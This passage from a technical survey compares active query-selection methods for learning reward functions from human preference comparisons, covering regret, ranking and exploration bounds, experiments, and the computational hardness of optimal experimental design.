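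In simulations with ten queries, Wilde and colleagues compared the maximum-regret method with one that selects queries by information gain about the weights. On a driving task with four features, the two methods found about equally good paths, although the information-gain method estimated the weights better. With more features, the information-gain method stopped improving after about six queries, and its median path cost stayed about 5% above the optimum. By the eighth query, three quarters of the maximum-regret runs had almost no excess cost. On a navigation task with 19 weights, nearly all maximum-regret runs found the best path within five queries, while the information-gain method still had an average excess cost of about 15% after eight. Neither method estimated the 19 weights well.

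Maximum-regret queries were also at least as easy to answer. The table gives the average chance that a simulated user picked the truly better path. The last two columns show how well two errors measured in training predicted the path error in new scenarios.

| Task | Correct answers, information gain | Correct answers, maximum regret | Correlation for path error | Correlation for weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
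| Driving | 84% | 94% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving, more features | 92% | 96% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Navigation | 99% | 99% | none | none |

Easy questions worked well here because the robot didn't already know the answers, even though the previous section found that comparisons with obvious answers reveal little. A person with w = 0 finds the short route clearly better, and a person with w = 3 finds the long route clearly better. Both answer easily, but the robot can't predict the answer until it knows the person's w.

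All the users in these experiments were simulated, and some of their preferences were strange, such as preferring a car that doesn't follow the road. The method also needs the best path for every sampled weight vector, but in the driving tasks the optimizer sometimes returned a poor one. Wilde and colleagues partly corrected this by checking the returned path against a stored set.

### Differences between plausible policies

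We can sometimes choose between two paths with less feedback than it takes to compare them in full, by asking only about where they differ. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta et al., 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be best in the time available. Of the four foods, both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only two questions instead of four, about the apple and the corn. The same cancellation appears in the exclusion inequality, where errors on pairs that two policies visit equally often have no effect. The current-solution rule uses the larger of the two occupancies instead of their difference, so it could ask about the cherry unnecessarily.

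The method samples reward functions that the answers support and finds a good policy for each. It then takes the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain and selects the query that should reduce this uncertainty most. The query can be a rating of one state, a rating of a trajectory or a comparison. Because the method uses probabilities instead of fixed intervals, a wrong answer shifts its estimates without permanently ruling out the true reward function.

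Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 ratings, regret was 2.4 for a swimming robot and 2.2 for a four-legged one, compared with at least 11.8 and 15 for the other methods. Each run took about 40 hours, while the other methods took two or three, because the method kept updating its candidate policies. Computing them only once cut the running time to between 10 and 20 hours but raised regret to 7.6 for the swimming robot and 12 for the four-legged one. On a simple driving task, the method also beat maximum-regret queries, but it did only slightly better than queries chosen for information gain about the whole reward. On standard simulated robot tasks with neural networks, it did better on average but worse than random queries in a few cases.

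These rules had little theory behind them. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learning from an expert's demonstrations and gives one query rule for estimating the reward and another for finding a good policy. The second has a regret bound, which the paper describes as the first in its setting. So far, both rules have been tested only in small grid worlds.

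### Dividing uncertainty by the margin

Where these methods aim at a good policy, Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair in the pool correctly. For a comparison with feature difference z, the reward model gets the order right if its error is smaller than the true gap ⟨θ, z⟩. A gap of 2 can tolerate an error of 1, but a gap of 0.1 can't. Their ideal design therefore divides the variance of each estimated gap by the square of the gap itself and minimizes the largest result:

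min over ρ of max over z of zᵀM⁻¹z / ⟨θ, z⟩²,

where M is the information matrix of the previous section. A G-optimal design leaves out the denominator, so it treats an uncertain gap of 2 and an equally uncertain gap of 0.1 as equally urgent.

Nobody knows the gaps in advance, so the algorithm approximates this design in rounds. After a warm-up, it estimates the gaps to within 1, then ½, then ¼, and so on. At the end of each round, it drops every comparison whose estimated gap exceeds the current precision, because the order of that pair is then clear. Later rounds concentrate on the pairs that remain. The team then labels all the comparisons from these rounds again and fits the model to the new answers alone, because the error bound holds only when the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on the answers used in the fit. Relabeling roughly doubles the number of labels needed after the warm-up.

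Zhao and Jun's greedy rule needs no optimization over designs. For each comparison, let û be the estimated gap and D its error margin, so the true gap probably lies between û − D and û + D. The rule picks the comparison with the largest D − |û|. Suppose one comparison has an estimated gap of 3 with a margin of 2, and another has a gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.8. A rule based on uncertainty alone picks the first. The greedy rule picks the second, which scores 0.6, because the sign of the first gap is already clear and its score is only −1.

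They show the benefit in a pool of d comparisons, each with its own coordinate, where one comparison has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A gap of size u needs on the order of 1/u² labels, so the hard comparison needs about 1/ε². Active preference optimization, the method of Das and colleagues, chooses comparisons by uncertainty alone and spreads the labels almost evenly, so each comparison gets about 1/ε² labels and the total is of order d/ε². The greedy rule stops labeling each easy comparison once its order is clear, which brings the total to order d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the greedy rule needs 200 labels instead of 10,000.

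The example favours the greedy rule because the comparisons share no features and only one of them is hard. If every gap were ε, both methods would need on the order of d/ε² labels.

Zhao and Jun compared the greedy rule with five other methods on Anthropic's preference data, using fixed features from Google's Gemma 2 model, choosing comparisons in batches of 50 and averaging over 50 runs. The greedy score combines the criteria used by two of these methods, D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling, which picks the comparisons with the smallest estimated gap. The greedy rule gave the most accurate predictions on held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. On the Nectar dataset, the greedy rule's advantage over uncertainty sampling disappeared in the later stages.

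A second test came closer to measuring regret. For each of 1,000 new prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses, each trained reward model picked one, and two larger reward models scored the choice. On average, the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at three labelling budgets. However, its gain over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The scores also came from models rather than people.

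Zhao and Jun separately tested the round-based algorithm on 100 artificial comparisons with 15 features, which they built to contain the kind of structure that the algorithm exploits. Sixty had large gaps, and the other 40 had very small ones that all depended on the same unfamiliar direction. Zhao and Jun counted the comparisons whose estimated gap exceeded its estimated error, and by this measure the algorithm did best with both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse because it kept selecting the 40 close pairs and learned little about the rest. The test used a practical version of the algorithm with a warm-up of only 75 labels.

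### Regret or correct ranking?

Keeping regret low can require far fewer labels than ranking every pair correctly. In the three-action example, choosing B instead of A keeps regret within the tolerance of 0.2, but a ranking method still needs enough labels to determine which is better.

When a prompt has two responses, the optimizer picks the one that looks better, and the most it can lose by doing so is the greedy score, D − |û|. Zhao and Jun's rule therefore always picks the prompt with the largest possible regret, as a regret-based method would, but the two methods stop at different points. A ranking is complete only when the score is below zero for every pair, while a team that tolerates a regret of 0.2 can stop when no score exceeds 0.2.

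The next table gives the approximate number of direct comparisons for each stopping point, using a one-sided 95% margin and assuming that the estimated gap equals the true gap.

| True gap | Labels to establish the order | Labels to limit regret to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A and C) | 14 | 10 |
| 0.1 (A and B) | 1,085 | 121 |
| 0.01 | 108,000 | 245 |

As the gap between two responses shrinks, the number of labels needed to rank them grows without limit, but the number needed to limit regret never exceeds about 271. Under either aim, a near-tie still needs more labels than an obvious comparison. The labels counted in the last column are used to show that the gap is small, not to determine which response is better.

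*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) also gives near-ties more labels, although its aim is low regret. Its method learns which language model should answer each prompt. It samples each pair of models in proportion to the variance of the comparison's outcome, m(1 − m), where m is the estimated chance that the first model wins. The effect is mild when gaps are small. If A, B and C were three models, the rule would give 38% of the comparisons to A and B, 32% to B and C, and 30% to A and C. Roy and colleagues prove that average regret shrinks as 1/√T after T comparisons and that no method can improve on this rate in general. Estimates from uniform sampling improve at the same rate, so the stronger evidence for their rule comes from their experiments, where it found the best models with fewer comparisons.

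With more than two responses per prompt, a full ranking also uses labels on pairs that can't affect the choice. If a fourth action were worth 0.05, establishing that it is better than C would take about 4,300 direct comparisons. A regret-based method would not collect them, because neither action can be the best once the team knows that both are well below A.

Zhao and Jun give two reasons for preferring the full ranking. One is that earlier work on regret looked only at the worst prompt and proved only worst-case guarantees, which don't improve when a problem is easy. This criticizes the existing theorems more than regret as a goal. Zhao and Jun note that designs for finding the single best option can also take the size of the gaps into account.

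Their other reason is that regret doesn't measure errors in ranking the responses below the best one. A reward model that identifies the best of three responses has zero regret even if it confuses the second and third, and they argue that a reward model should judge the relative quality of all responses. This matters in training because an optimizer with a KL penalty spreads probability over many responses and rarely reaches the best one. But swapping two responses with nearly equal rewards does little harm. The serious errors are between responses of very different quality, and a ranking criterion counts both kinds of error equally.

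A perfect ranking can also leave high regret when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a policy can choose outcome B for certain or an even chance of A or C, and the true values of these options are 0.9 and 0.5. A reward model that gives A, B and C the rewards 1, 0.1 and 0 ranks all three correctly, but it assigns 0.1 to B and 0.5 to the gamble. The optimizer takes the gamble, with a regret of 0.4. Zhao and Jun's setting avoids this problem because the policy picks a response directly, but a reward model for a robot in an unpredictable environment has to capture the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order.

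The best argument for learning more about the reward than one good policy requires is that a team may reuse the reward model. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) consider the case where people teach a reward in simulation and a real robot then uses it. A comparison that couldn't change the best policy in the simulator may matter on the robot. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, which aims at a good policy in a single environment. In the navigation task of Wilde and colleagues, low error on one route predicted nothing about error on other routes, because each route depended on different local features.

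Ellis and colleagues let the team choose what the reward model should get right by picking a measure of agreement between two reward functions. The method then selects the query expected to bring two functions drawn from the updated beliefs into closest agreement. One measure gives each trajectory a probability proportional to e raised to its reward, then compares the probabilities under the two functions. For the three actions, swapping the rewards of A and B gives a distance of 0.06, while swapping those of A and C gives 0.39. The measure covers the whole ranking but gives little weight to near-ties.

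The team can also compute agreement on trajectories from the environment where it will use the reward. In simulated tests, Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to new settings. Unlike maximum-regret queries, the approach doesn't require the best policy for every possible reward. However, it needs a representative sample of the situations the system will later face, because nothing in the method directs queries toward situations the sample leaves out.

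## What if the states worth labelling must first be reached?

The designs so far assume that a team can show people any candidate. This is nearly true for a chatbot, because anyone can type a prompt and a response. A robot usually has to get into a situation before people can judge what it does there, and the team may not know in advance how to get it there. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, point out that the agent may be unable to reach the state-action pairs most useful for fitting a reward function.

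The team must now budget both environment steps, which use computing time or wear down a robot, and labels, which take people's time. It can need far more steps than labels. Kong and Yang cite PEBBLE, a method that learned complex tasks from between 100 and 1,000 human answers but about a million environment steps.

The two-step problem from the section on coverage shows what the agent must learn by trying actions and what requires human labels. There, the action "right" leads to state R only one time in ten. Seeing each of the two actions in R once takes 20 episodes on average, and estimating the one-in-ten chance to within 0.02 takes about 860 tries of "right". Neither requires a label. Once the agent has recorded a visit to R, the team can show the recording to as many people as it wants. If the team can describe R in words or render it on a screen, people can even label it before the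 agent gets there. But the team still needs the roughly 860 tries to learn how often a policy would end up in R.

Random actions may almost never reach distant states. Suppose a corridor has 20 steps, and at each one, one of two actions moves the agent forward while the other ends the episode. Random actions reach the end about once in a million episodes, while an agent that remembers which actions failed reaches it within 21 episodes.

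### Explore first, label second

In Kong and Yang's method, the agent first explores without any reward, collecting enough data to plan well for any reward function it is given later. People then label a small subset of the recorded pairs, and a planner computes a policy from the recordings and the learned reward, with no further steps in the environment. A team with several tasks in the same environment can reuse the recordings and collect only new labels. Guaranteeing a good policy for each of N tasks multiplies the number of episodes only by a power of log N.

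During exploration, the algorithm uses a bonus in place of the missing reward. With a finite number of states, the bonus for a pair visited n times combines a term proportional to 1/√n with one proportional to 1/n, so it shrinks with more visits. Before each episode, the algorithm uses the data so far to compute a policy that should collect a high total bonus, and the agent follows it. Because the total covers the whole episode, the agent will cross familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones, as the corridor requires.

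When the transition probabilities are linear in known features φ, the bonus is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past visits. Here φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is a prediction variance computed from visits instead of labels.

### Querying where plausible reward functions disagree

In the second phase, people say whether an action in a given state is good or bad. Let f*(z) be the probability that a person calls the state-action pair z good. The true reward of z is 1 if f*(z) is above one half, and 0 otherwise. The team assumes that f* belongs to a known class of functions, such as those linear in d features.

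For each step of the episode, the algorithm builds a list of queries one at a time. It gives every recorded pair the score

b(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)|,

where f and f′ range over all functions in the class whose squared differences on the queries already listed add up to at most c². Answers to those queries could hardly tell two such functions apart, so b(z) measures how far plausible functions can still disagree about z. The algorithm adds the pair with the largest score to the list and recomputes the scores.

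For linear functions, and ignoring any limit on the size of the weights, the score is

b(z) = c · √(φ(z)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z)),

where S is the sum of φφᵀ over the queries listed so far. The algorithm therefore picks the pair with the largest prediction variance, which is also the pair that raises the determinant of S the most. In this case the method is a greedy version of D-optimal design, restricted to what the agent has recorded.

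The scores don't depend on people's answers, so the team can collect all the labels in one batch. It then estimates f* with a least-squares fit to the labels and sets the learned reward to 1 wherever the estimate is above one half.

### Why the label count doesn't depend on the regret target

Kong and Yang prove that on the order of H·D²/Δ² labels, ignoring logarithms, are enough for the learned reward to be correct on every recorded pair with high probability. H is the number of steps in an episode, and D measures the complexity of the function class and is of order d for linear functions. On every pair, f* must differ from one half by more than the margin Δ. If people give the right answer at least 80% of the time on every pair, the margin is about 0.3.

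The regret target ε doesn't appear in this formula. Once the estimate is within Δ of f*, both lie on the same side of one half, so rounding to 0 or 1 removes the remaining error. Further labels would make the estimate more accurate without changing the reward.

The remaining regret comes from the environment. With S states and A actions, the number of episodes is of order H⁴SA/ε² when ε is small, so halving the target ε quadruples the number of episodes but leaves the amount of labelling unchanged. The exploration also has to cover the states that any policy is likely to visit. If a reward function from a limited class is correct on all the recordings, it will then rarely be wrong elsewhere.

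The margin is a strong assumption because it must hold on every pair. One borderline action that no sensible policy would take can determine Δ. A margin of 0.3 makes 1/Δ² about 11, a margin of 0.05 makes it 400, and the bound grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. The assumption can fail for someone who is reliable on most pairs but undecided about a few. Kong and Yang defend it by arguing that a person who gives near-random answers couldn't help anyway, and they also extend the method to a weaker assumption about noise.

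Binary rewards also hide differences in quality. In the three-action example, people might call A and B good and C bad. A and B then get the same learned reward, so always choosing B has zero regret under that reward, although it loses 0.1 under the original rewards. If the reward is graded, a smaller regret target requires more labels again. The bound for binary rewards does not depend on ε, so a team that can tolerate more regret saves no labels under it.

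Kong and Yang tested the method on a random two-step problem with 20 states, using a response function with five features and a margin of 0.05. They averaged the results over 100 trials, each with 2,000 environment steps of exploration. The greedy rule needed about 70 labels to reduce regret to 0.02 and about 150 to reduce it to 0.01. Choosing recorded pairs at random took about 200 labels to reach 0.02. With 100 labels, average regret was 0.05 for a margin of 0.02, 0.02 for a margin of 0.05, and 0.005 for a margin of 0.1.

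These budgets are far below the theorem's, which is about 20,000 labels here before constants and logarithms. With so few labels, some learned rewards were still wrong, so regret depended on the number of labels. Halving regret took about twice as many labels. The experiment therefore supports the greedy rule more than it supports the independence result. The simulated answers also came from the same kind of linear function that the algorithm fitted.

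If a team has only old recordings and can't explore, the bound on labels stays the same, but the regret bound depends on how often the recordings contain the pairs that the best policy visits. A pair with n recorded visits contributes to the regret bound in proportion to 1/√(n + 1), and extra labels can't make up for missing visits.

### Choosing trajectories before asking anyone

Teams can separate exploration from labelling in the same way when people compare whole trajectories. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) choose every trajectory before collecting any feedback on the reward.

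The agent first explores until it has a model of the transitions that is accurate, on average, along the path of every policy under consideration. The next step needs neither the environment nor people. For each policy, the algorithm uses the model to estimate φ(π), the expected sum of features along the policy's path. It then finds the two policies with the largest value of

(φ(π) − φ(π′))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(π) − φ(π′)),

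where Σ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. It adds the outer product of this feature difference to Σ and repeats the search, N times in all. The agent runs each chosen pair of policies once, and people compare the resulting N pairs of trajectories, in parallel if the team likes. Maximum likelihood gives the reward weights, and a planner finds the best policy under them.

The section on optimal designs used the same variance, with the best policy as one of the two policies. Since nobody knows the best policy yet, Zhan and colleagues reduce the variance for the two policies that are hardest to tell apart from the data.

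The bound follows from two estimates, given here without logarithms or factors for the number of steps and the lengths of the vectors. Because each round targets the largest remaining variance, that variance is of order d/N after N rounds. The squared error of the fitted weights, measured by Σ, is of order κ²d, where κ is again the inverse of the smallest logistic slope. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the squared error in the value gap between any two policies is at most the product of these two quantities, κ²d²/N. A regret of ε therefore requires on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons.

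The numbers of states and actions affect only the exploration, which takes on the order of (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories. An earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues has the same bound on trajectories but asks people about every pair, so it needs that many labels too. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features and trajectories whose rewards differ by at most 2, κ is about 9.5, S²Ad is 200 million and κ²d² is about 36,000. By these bounds, separating exploration from labelling cuts the number of labels by a factor of about 5,500 but doesn't reduce the number of trajectories. Collecting that many trajectories might be feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot.

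Zhan and colleagues remove the dependence on the number of states when both rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Each coordinate of φ(π) is the value π would have if the corresponding feature were the reward, so standard policy evaluation methods can estimate φ(π) without a full model of the transitions.

The factor κ² can still make the number of labels very large. If each of ten steps gives a reward of up to 1, the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by 10, and κ² is about 490 million. Zhan and colleagues therefore also consider comparisons between two actions in the same state. They assume that people judge each action by its advantage, meaning how much it changes the total reward if the agent acts optimally afterwards. If no single mistake lowers the total reward by more than 1, κ² is about 26.

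This makes the comparison harder for people, who have to foresee the consequences of each action under the best future behaviour. It also ties their answers to one environment, because an advantage depends on the transitions as well as the reward. A team that changes the environment therefore can't simply reuse what it learned.

### Sampling a reward instead of searching over policies

Finding the two policies that the data distinguish least well is computationally hard, for reasons given in the next section. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replace this search with an ordinary planning problem.

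In each round, their basic algorithm fits the weights θ̂ to the comparisons so far and draws random weights from a normal distribution centred on θ̂. The distribution is widest in the directions that the comparisons have measured least. A planning oracle, which returns a near-optimal policy for any reward function, then finds a policy for the reward function defined by the random weights. The agent runs this policy and the one from the previous round, and a person compares the two trajectories. If the comparisons contain little information about some kind of behaviour, the random weights will sometimes assign it a high reward, and the agent will try it.

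A version for pure exploration centres the distribution on zero, so only uncertainty guides the agent. The agent can behave badly while learning, but its final policy has regret of at most ε after on the order of κd³/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof shows that each draw has at least an 8.6% chance of making exploration look as valuable as the most optimistic plausible reward would. This requires a wider distribution, which adds a factor of d to the number of rounds.

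The next table separates the two budgets. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and the last two rows also leave out factors for the number of steps.

| Method | Episodes or pairs of trajectories | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Good-or-bad labels with a margin | H⁴SA/ε² | H·D²/Δ² |
| Trajectories chosen before labelling | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |
| Sampled rewards | κd³/ε², plus whatever the planning oracle uses | κd³/ε² |

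Sampling rewards needs fewer labels than choosing all the trajectories in advance when κ is larger than d, and more when κ is smaller. With d = 20 features and κ = 150, sampling needs 1.2 million/ε² labels and choosing in advance needs 9 million/ε². With κ = 9.5, sampling needs about 76,000/ε² and choosing in advance about 36,000/ε².

### Labelling in batches

The basic algorithm needs a person in every round and asks about every pair, including uninformative ones. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also give a version that gathers trajectory pairs without asking anyone, until labelling them all would multiply the determinant of the design matrix by 1 + C. It then chooses queries from the batch greedily, each time taking the pair that raises the determinant most, and stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would give.

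Suppose the design matrix starts as the identity, and a batch contains 100 pairs with the feature difference (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). Labelling all 101 pairs once would raise the determinant to 101 × 2 = 202. Greedy selection alternates between the two directions and passes 202 after 27 labels. But 13 or 14 of those labels are for the same pair of trajectories, and repeating the question helps only if the answers are independent.

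The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For example, 10,000 rounds need at most about 180 batches when there are 20 features, C = 1, and each trajectory's feature vector has length at most 1. Many people can work on a batch at once.

For the batched version, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues show that cumulative regret after T rounds is at most of order √((1 + C)κd³T), up to logarithms. Picking one of the policies at random therefore gives an expected regret that shrinks as 1/√T. The theorem doesn't guarantee any saving in labels, and in general it couldn't, because the paper cites a result by Sekhari and colleagues showing that keeping cumulative regret to order √T takes a number of queries proportional to T in the worst case.

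*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) makes this trade-off explicit for problems with linear transitions. Its algorithm also draws random reward weights, but it requests a comparison between two trajectories only when the estimated gap in their rewards differs enough, on average, between two random draws. For any b up to 1/2, cumulative regret over T rounds grows as T^(1−b) and the number of comparisons as T^(2b). Ignoring all other factors, 10,000 comparisons over 10,000 rounds would give a cumulative regret of about 100, while 100 comparisons would give about 1,000.

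Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, using ten random seeds for each. They generated preferences from the task's built-in reward instead of asking people. Each run had 30 rounds of five comparisons, so the basic algorithm used at most 150. All the versions did about as well as a standard learner that saw the true reward 4.9 million times. The version with batches and optimal design scored highest and needed "significantly fewer" comparisons than the others.

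The saving applies only to labels. The standard learner made 50 training updates, while the preference-based algorithms made 30 in each of 30 rounds, or 900 in total. If every update used the same amount of data, the preference-based algorithms took about 88 million environment steps, 18 times as many as the standard learner. Cartpole is also an easy task, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues name harder tasks and real human feedback as the next tests.

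### When optimism collects the wrong comparisons

Language models don't need to travel to a state, but if a team labels only what the current policy writes, a response that the policy almost never produces is as hard to reach as the end of the corridor. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that methods meant to encourage exploration can make this worse.

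The methods they study are optimistic, which means that among reward functions that fit the answers about equally well, the methods favour those under which the best policy would gain most over a fixed baseline policy. One method, VPO, then draws both responses for the next comparison from the policy that maximizes the chosen reward minus a KL penalty of weight β.

In Li and Yan's first example, one action has reward 1, two others have reward 0, and the baseline mostly picks the good action. The first comparison uses actions drawn uniformly at random, so with probability 4/9 it misses the good action and the answers contain no information about it. Since the method measures gains relative to the baseline, it can then maximize the possible gain by assuming that the good action is worthless. The next policy therefore almost never picks the good action, and the next comparison is again between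 the two bad ones. This reduces uncertainty about how the bad actions compare with each other, but not about how they compare with the good one.

With probability at least 16%, the policy falls short of the best by at least 0.5 in every round from the second up to round e^(r/β)/2, where r is the largest possible reward and r/β is at least 3. Cumulative regret grows linearly over this period, which lasts about 240 million rounds when r = 1 and β = 0.05. A team that could choose its comparisons freely would avoid this, because any sensible design for three actions includes all three.

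Drawing one response from the current policy and the other from a fixed reference policy, as XPO and SELM do, can also fail. In the second example, the reference policy nearly always picks a very bad action and picks each of two better ones with probability q. Almost every comparison is then between a better action and the very bad one. The answer is obvious, so the labels don't show which of the two better actions is best. With probability at least 1/64, the policy stays at least 0.01 below the best until round 1/q or round e^r/2, whichever comes first. This result is weaker than the first because both the probability and the loss are small.

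Li and Yan address this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and by using the current policy as the baseline when fitting the next reward. In the first example, a policy stuck on the two bad actions becomes the baseline, so the possible gain is now largest if the good action has a high reward. The next policy tries the good action, which is then compared with a bad one. As the policies improve, both responses in the comparison improve, which avoids the obvious answers of the second example. Wu and Sun also compare successive policies, because two samples from one policy become nearly identical as it settles on a single behaviour.

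With this scheme, cumulative regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), provided the reference policy doesn't disagree too strongly with people's preferences. The exponent is about 0.505 for β = 0.02 and 2/3 for β = 1. Earlier regret bounds for optimistic methods have a better exponent, 1/2, but also include a factor exponential in quantities such as r/β. Li and Yan conjecture that removing this factor always requires a worse exponent. Their proof of the new bound covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the bound contains the square of the number of responses, so it gives no useful guarantee for a policy that can write any text.

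## Which parts of the problem are computationally hard?

Finding the two policies that the data distinguish least well is computationally hard, even when the transitions are known. Other steps, such as computing a G-optimal design over a million responses, look just as hard but are routine. Hardness affects how many labels a team needs because the known workarounds for hard steps have weaker guarantees.

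A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for a large class of problems, including many for which researchers have found none after decades of trying. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input.

### Fractional designs over a list

Computing a D-optimal design is tractable when every candidate is listed and the shares can be fractions, because the logarithm of the determinant is concave. That design is also G-optimal.

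Some tractable methods are still too slow for large pools of candidates. *Approximation Algorithms for D-optimal Design* (Singh and Xie, 2018) gives a general method whose running time is of order n⁵ for n candidates. For the pool of 1.9 million comparisons, n⁵ is about 2.5 × 10³¹. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm is practical because each step computes each candidate's prediction variance only once. With 768 features, a step takes about a trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

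### Whole labels

The problem becomes NP-hard when each candidate must get a whole number of labels. Allen-Zhu and colleagues list one standard criterion that remains easy to optimize, T-optimality, which maximizes the sum of the squared lengths of the labelled vectors. Labelling the longest vectors achieves this but ignores their directions. In the earlier pool of 990 common and 10 rare responses, every feature vector has length one, so even a selection with no rare responses is T-optimal.

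The difficulty of D-optimality is easiest to see when the team can collect only as many labels as there are features, d. It then has to find the d candidates whose feature vectors span the largest volume. With 1,000 candidates and d = 20, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible choices. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a proof by Summa and colleagues that, for some constant factor, no efficient algorithm can always get within that factor of the best determinant unless NP-hard problems have efficient algorithms.

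Larger budgets make good approximations possible. Researchers usually measure an approximation's quality by the d-th root of the determinant, which doubles when every label is collected twice. For any budget of at least d labels, Singh and Xie's algorithm reaches at least 1/e (about 37%) of the optimum. It computes the fractional design, then randomly selects a set of candidates with probability proportional to the product of their shares. Singh and Xie also show how to remove the randomness.

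*A Local Search Framework for Experimental Design* (Lau and Zhou, 2020) analyzes Fedorov's exchange method, which is older and simpler. The method starts with any selection and swaps labelled candidates for unlabelled ones, one at a time, until no swap raises the determinant. With b labels and no repeats, it reaches at least (b − d − 1)/b of the optimum.

The next table applies the guarantees to 768 features, the number in the small GPT-2.

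| Method | Repeated labels | What the guarantee covers | Labels that ensure a result within 10% of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, Singh and Xie | Yes | Determinant | 7,670 |
| Exchange, Lau and Zhou | No | Determinant | 8,449 |
| Random selection, Singh and Xie | No | Determinant | 33,500 |
| Rounding up, Landolt and colleagues | Yes | Worst prediction variance | 3.2 million |
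| Swapping, Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Either | Any standard criterion | 24.6 million |

Only the last two rows limit the worst prediction variance, which the regret guarantees depend on. Landolt and colleagues show that rounding up keeps this variance at or below d/(K − d(d + 1)/2) with K labels, while no design can get below d/K. The loss from rounding therefore becomes negligible once K is much larger than d²/2. Requiring whole numbers of labels is an obstacle when the budget is only a few labels per feature, or when each candidate can get only one label. In the second case, the 24.6 million labels would also require 24.6 million different candidates.

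### What greedy selection guarantees

Many methods skip the fractional design and add one query at a time, always choosing the one that raises the determinant most. The logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, so a given label adds less when there are already more labels. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection on such a function reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, provided the function is never negative and never falls when a label is added.

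Schlaginhaufen and colleagues apply this theorem to their batches of trajectory pairs. They initialize the design matrix to the identity matrix times a constant of at least one, which keeps the logarithm nonnegative. Singh and Xie point out that the logarithm can otherwise be negative, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

A guarantee of 63% of the best log-determinant still allows very poor coverage. Suppose there are 20 features, each candidate has exactly one of them, the design matrix starts at the identity, and the team can collect 2,000 labels. The best design gives each feature 100 labels, and the logarithm of its determinant is 92.3. A design that ignores eight features and splits the labels evenly among the other 12 reaches 61.5, which is 67% of the best value, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Greedy selection finds the best design in this example because it always labels the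 feature with the fewest labels so far.

A near-optimal determinant doesn't guarantee good coverage either. If one of the 20 features gets a single label and the others share the remaining 1,999 equally, the d-th root of the determinant is still 83% of the optimum, ignoring the initial identity matrix, but the worst prediction variance is 100 times the optimum. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem shows that the two criteria agree at the optimum, but this agreement doesn't extend to designs near it. With a listed pool, a team can compute the largest prediction variance and add labels where the variance is too high.

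The distinction also matters for the number of batches in Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' method. One step of their proof assumes that greedy selection raises the determinant itself above a constant multiple of its target, which a bound on the logarithm doesn't imply. A simple repair is to label every pair in the batch once whenever greedy selection runs out of labels before reaching the target.

### From a list to all policies

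When the candidates are policies, listing them is rarely possible. A problem with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, even if the choice of action depends only on the state. The program has to search for the policy with the largest prediction variance,

v(φ(π)) = φ(π)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(π),

without examining them one by one.

Ordinary planning also searches among a trillion policies, but it maximizes a sum of rewards. The best action in a state therefore doesn't depend on what the policy does in unrelated states, so dynamic programming can work backwards from the last step. Prediction variance, however, is a squared length, so two states' contributions to the same feature can reinforce each other or cancel. The best action in one state can then depend on the choices in all the others.

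Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) for the hardness of this search. In that paper, the learner sees only the total reward of each trajectory, and one of the algorithms chooses the policy that maximizes estimated value plus a multiple of √v(φ(π)). Efroni and colleagues note that this means maximizing a convex function, which is NP-hard in general according to a result they cite, and that dynamic programming doesn't apply.

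A short reduction from a well-known graph problem shows that the search over policies is hard, despite the special structure of occupancy measures. Policies need their own proof because convex maximization is hard in general but easy in some cases. For example, finding the largest prediction variance in a listed pool is a convex maximization that takes one pass through the list.

### The maximum-cut reduction

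The maximum-cut problem, or MAX-CUT, is to split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. It is NP-hard.

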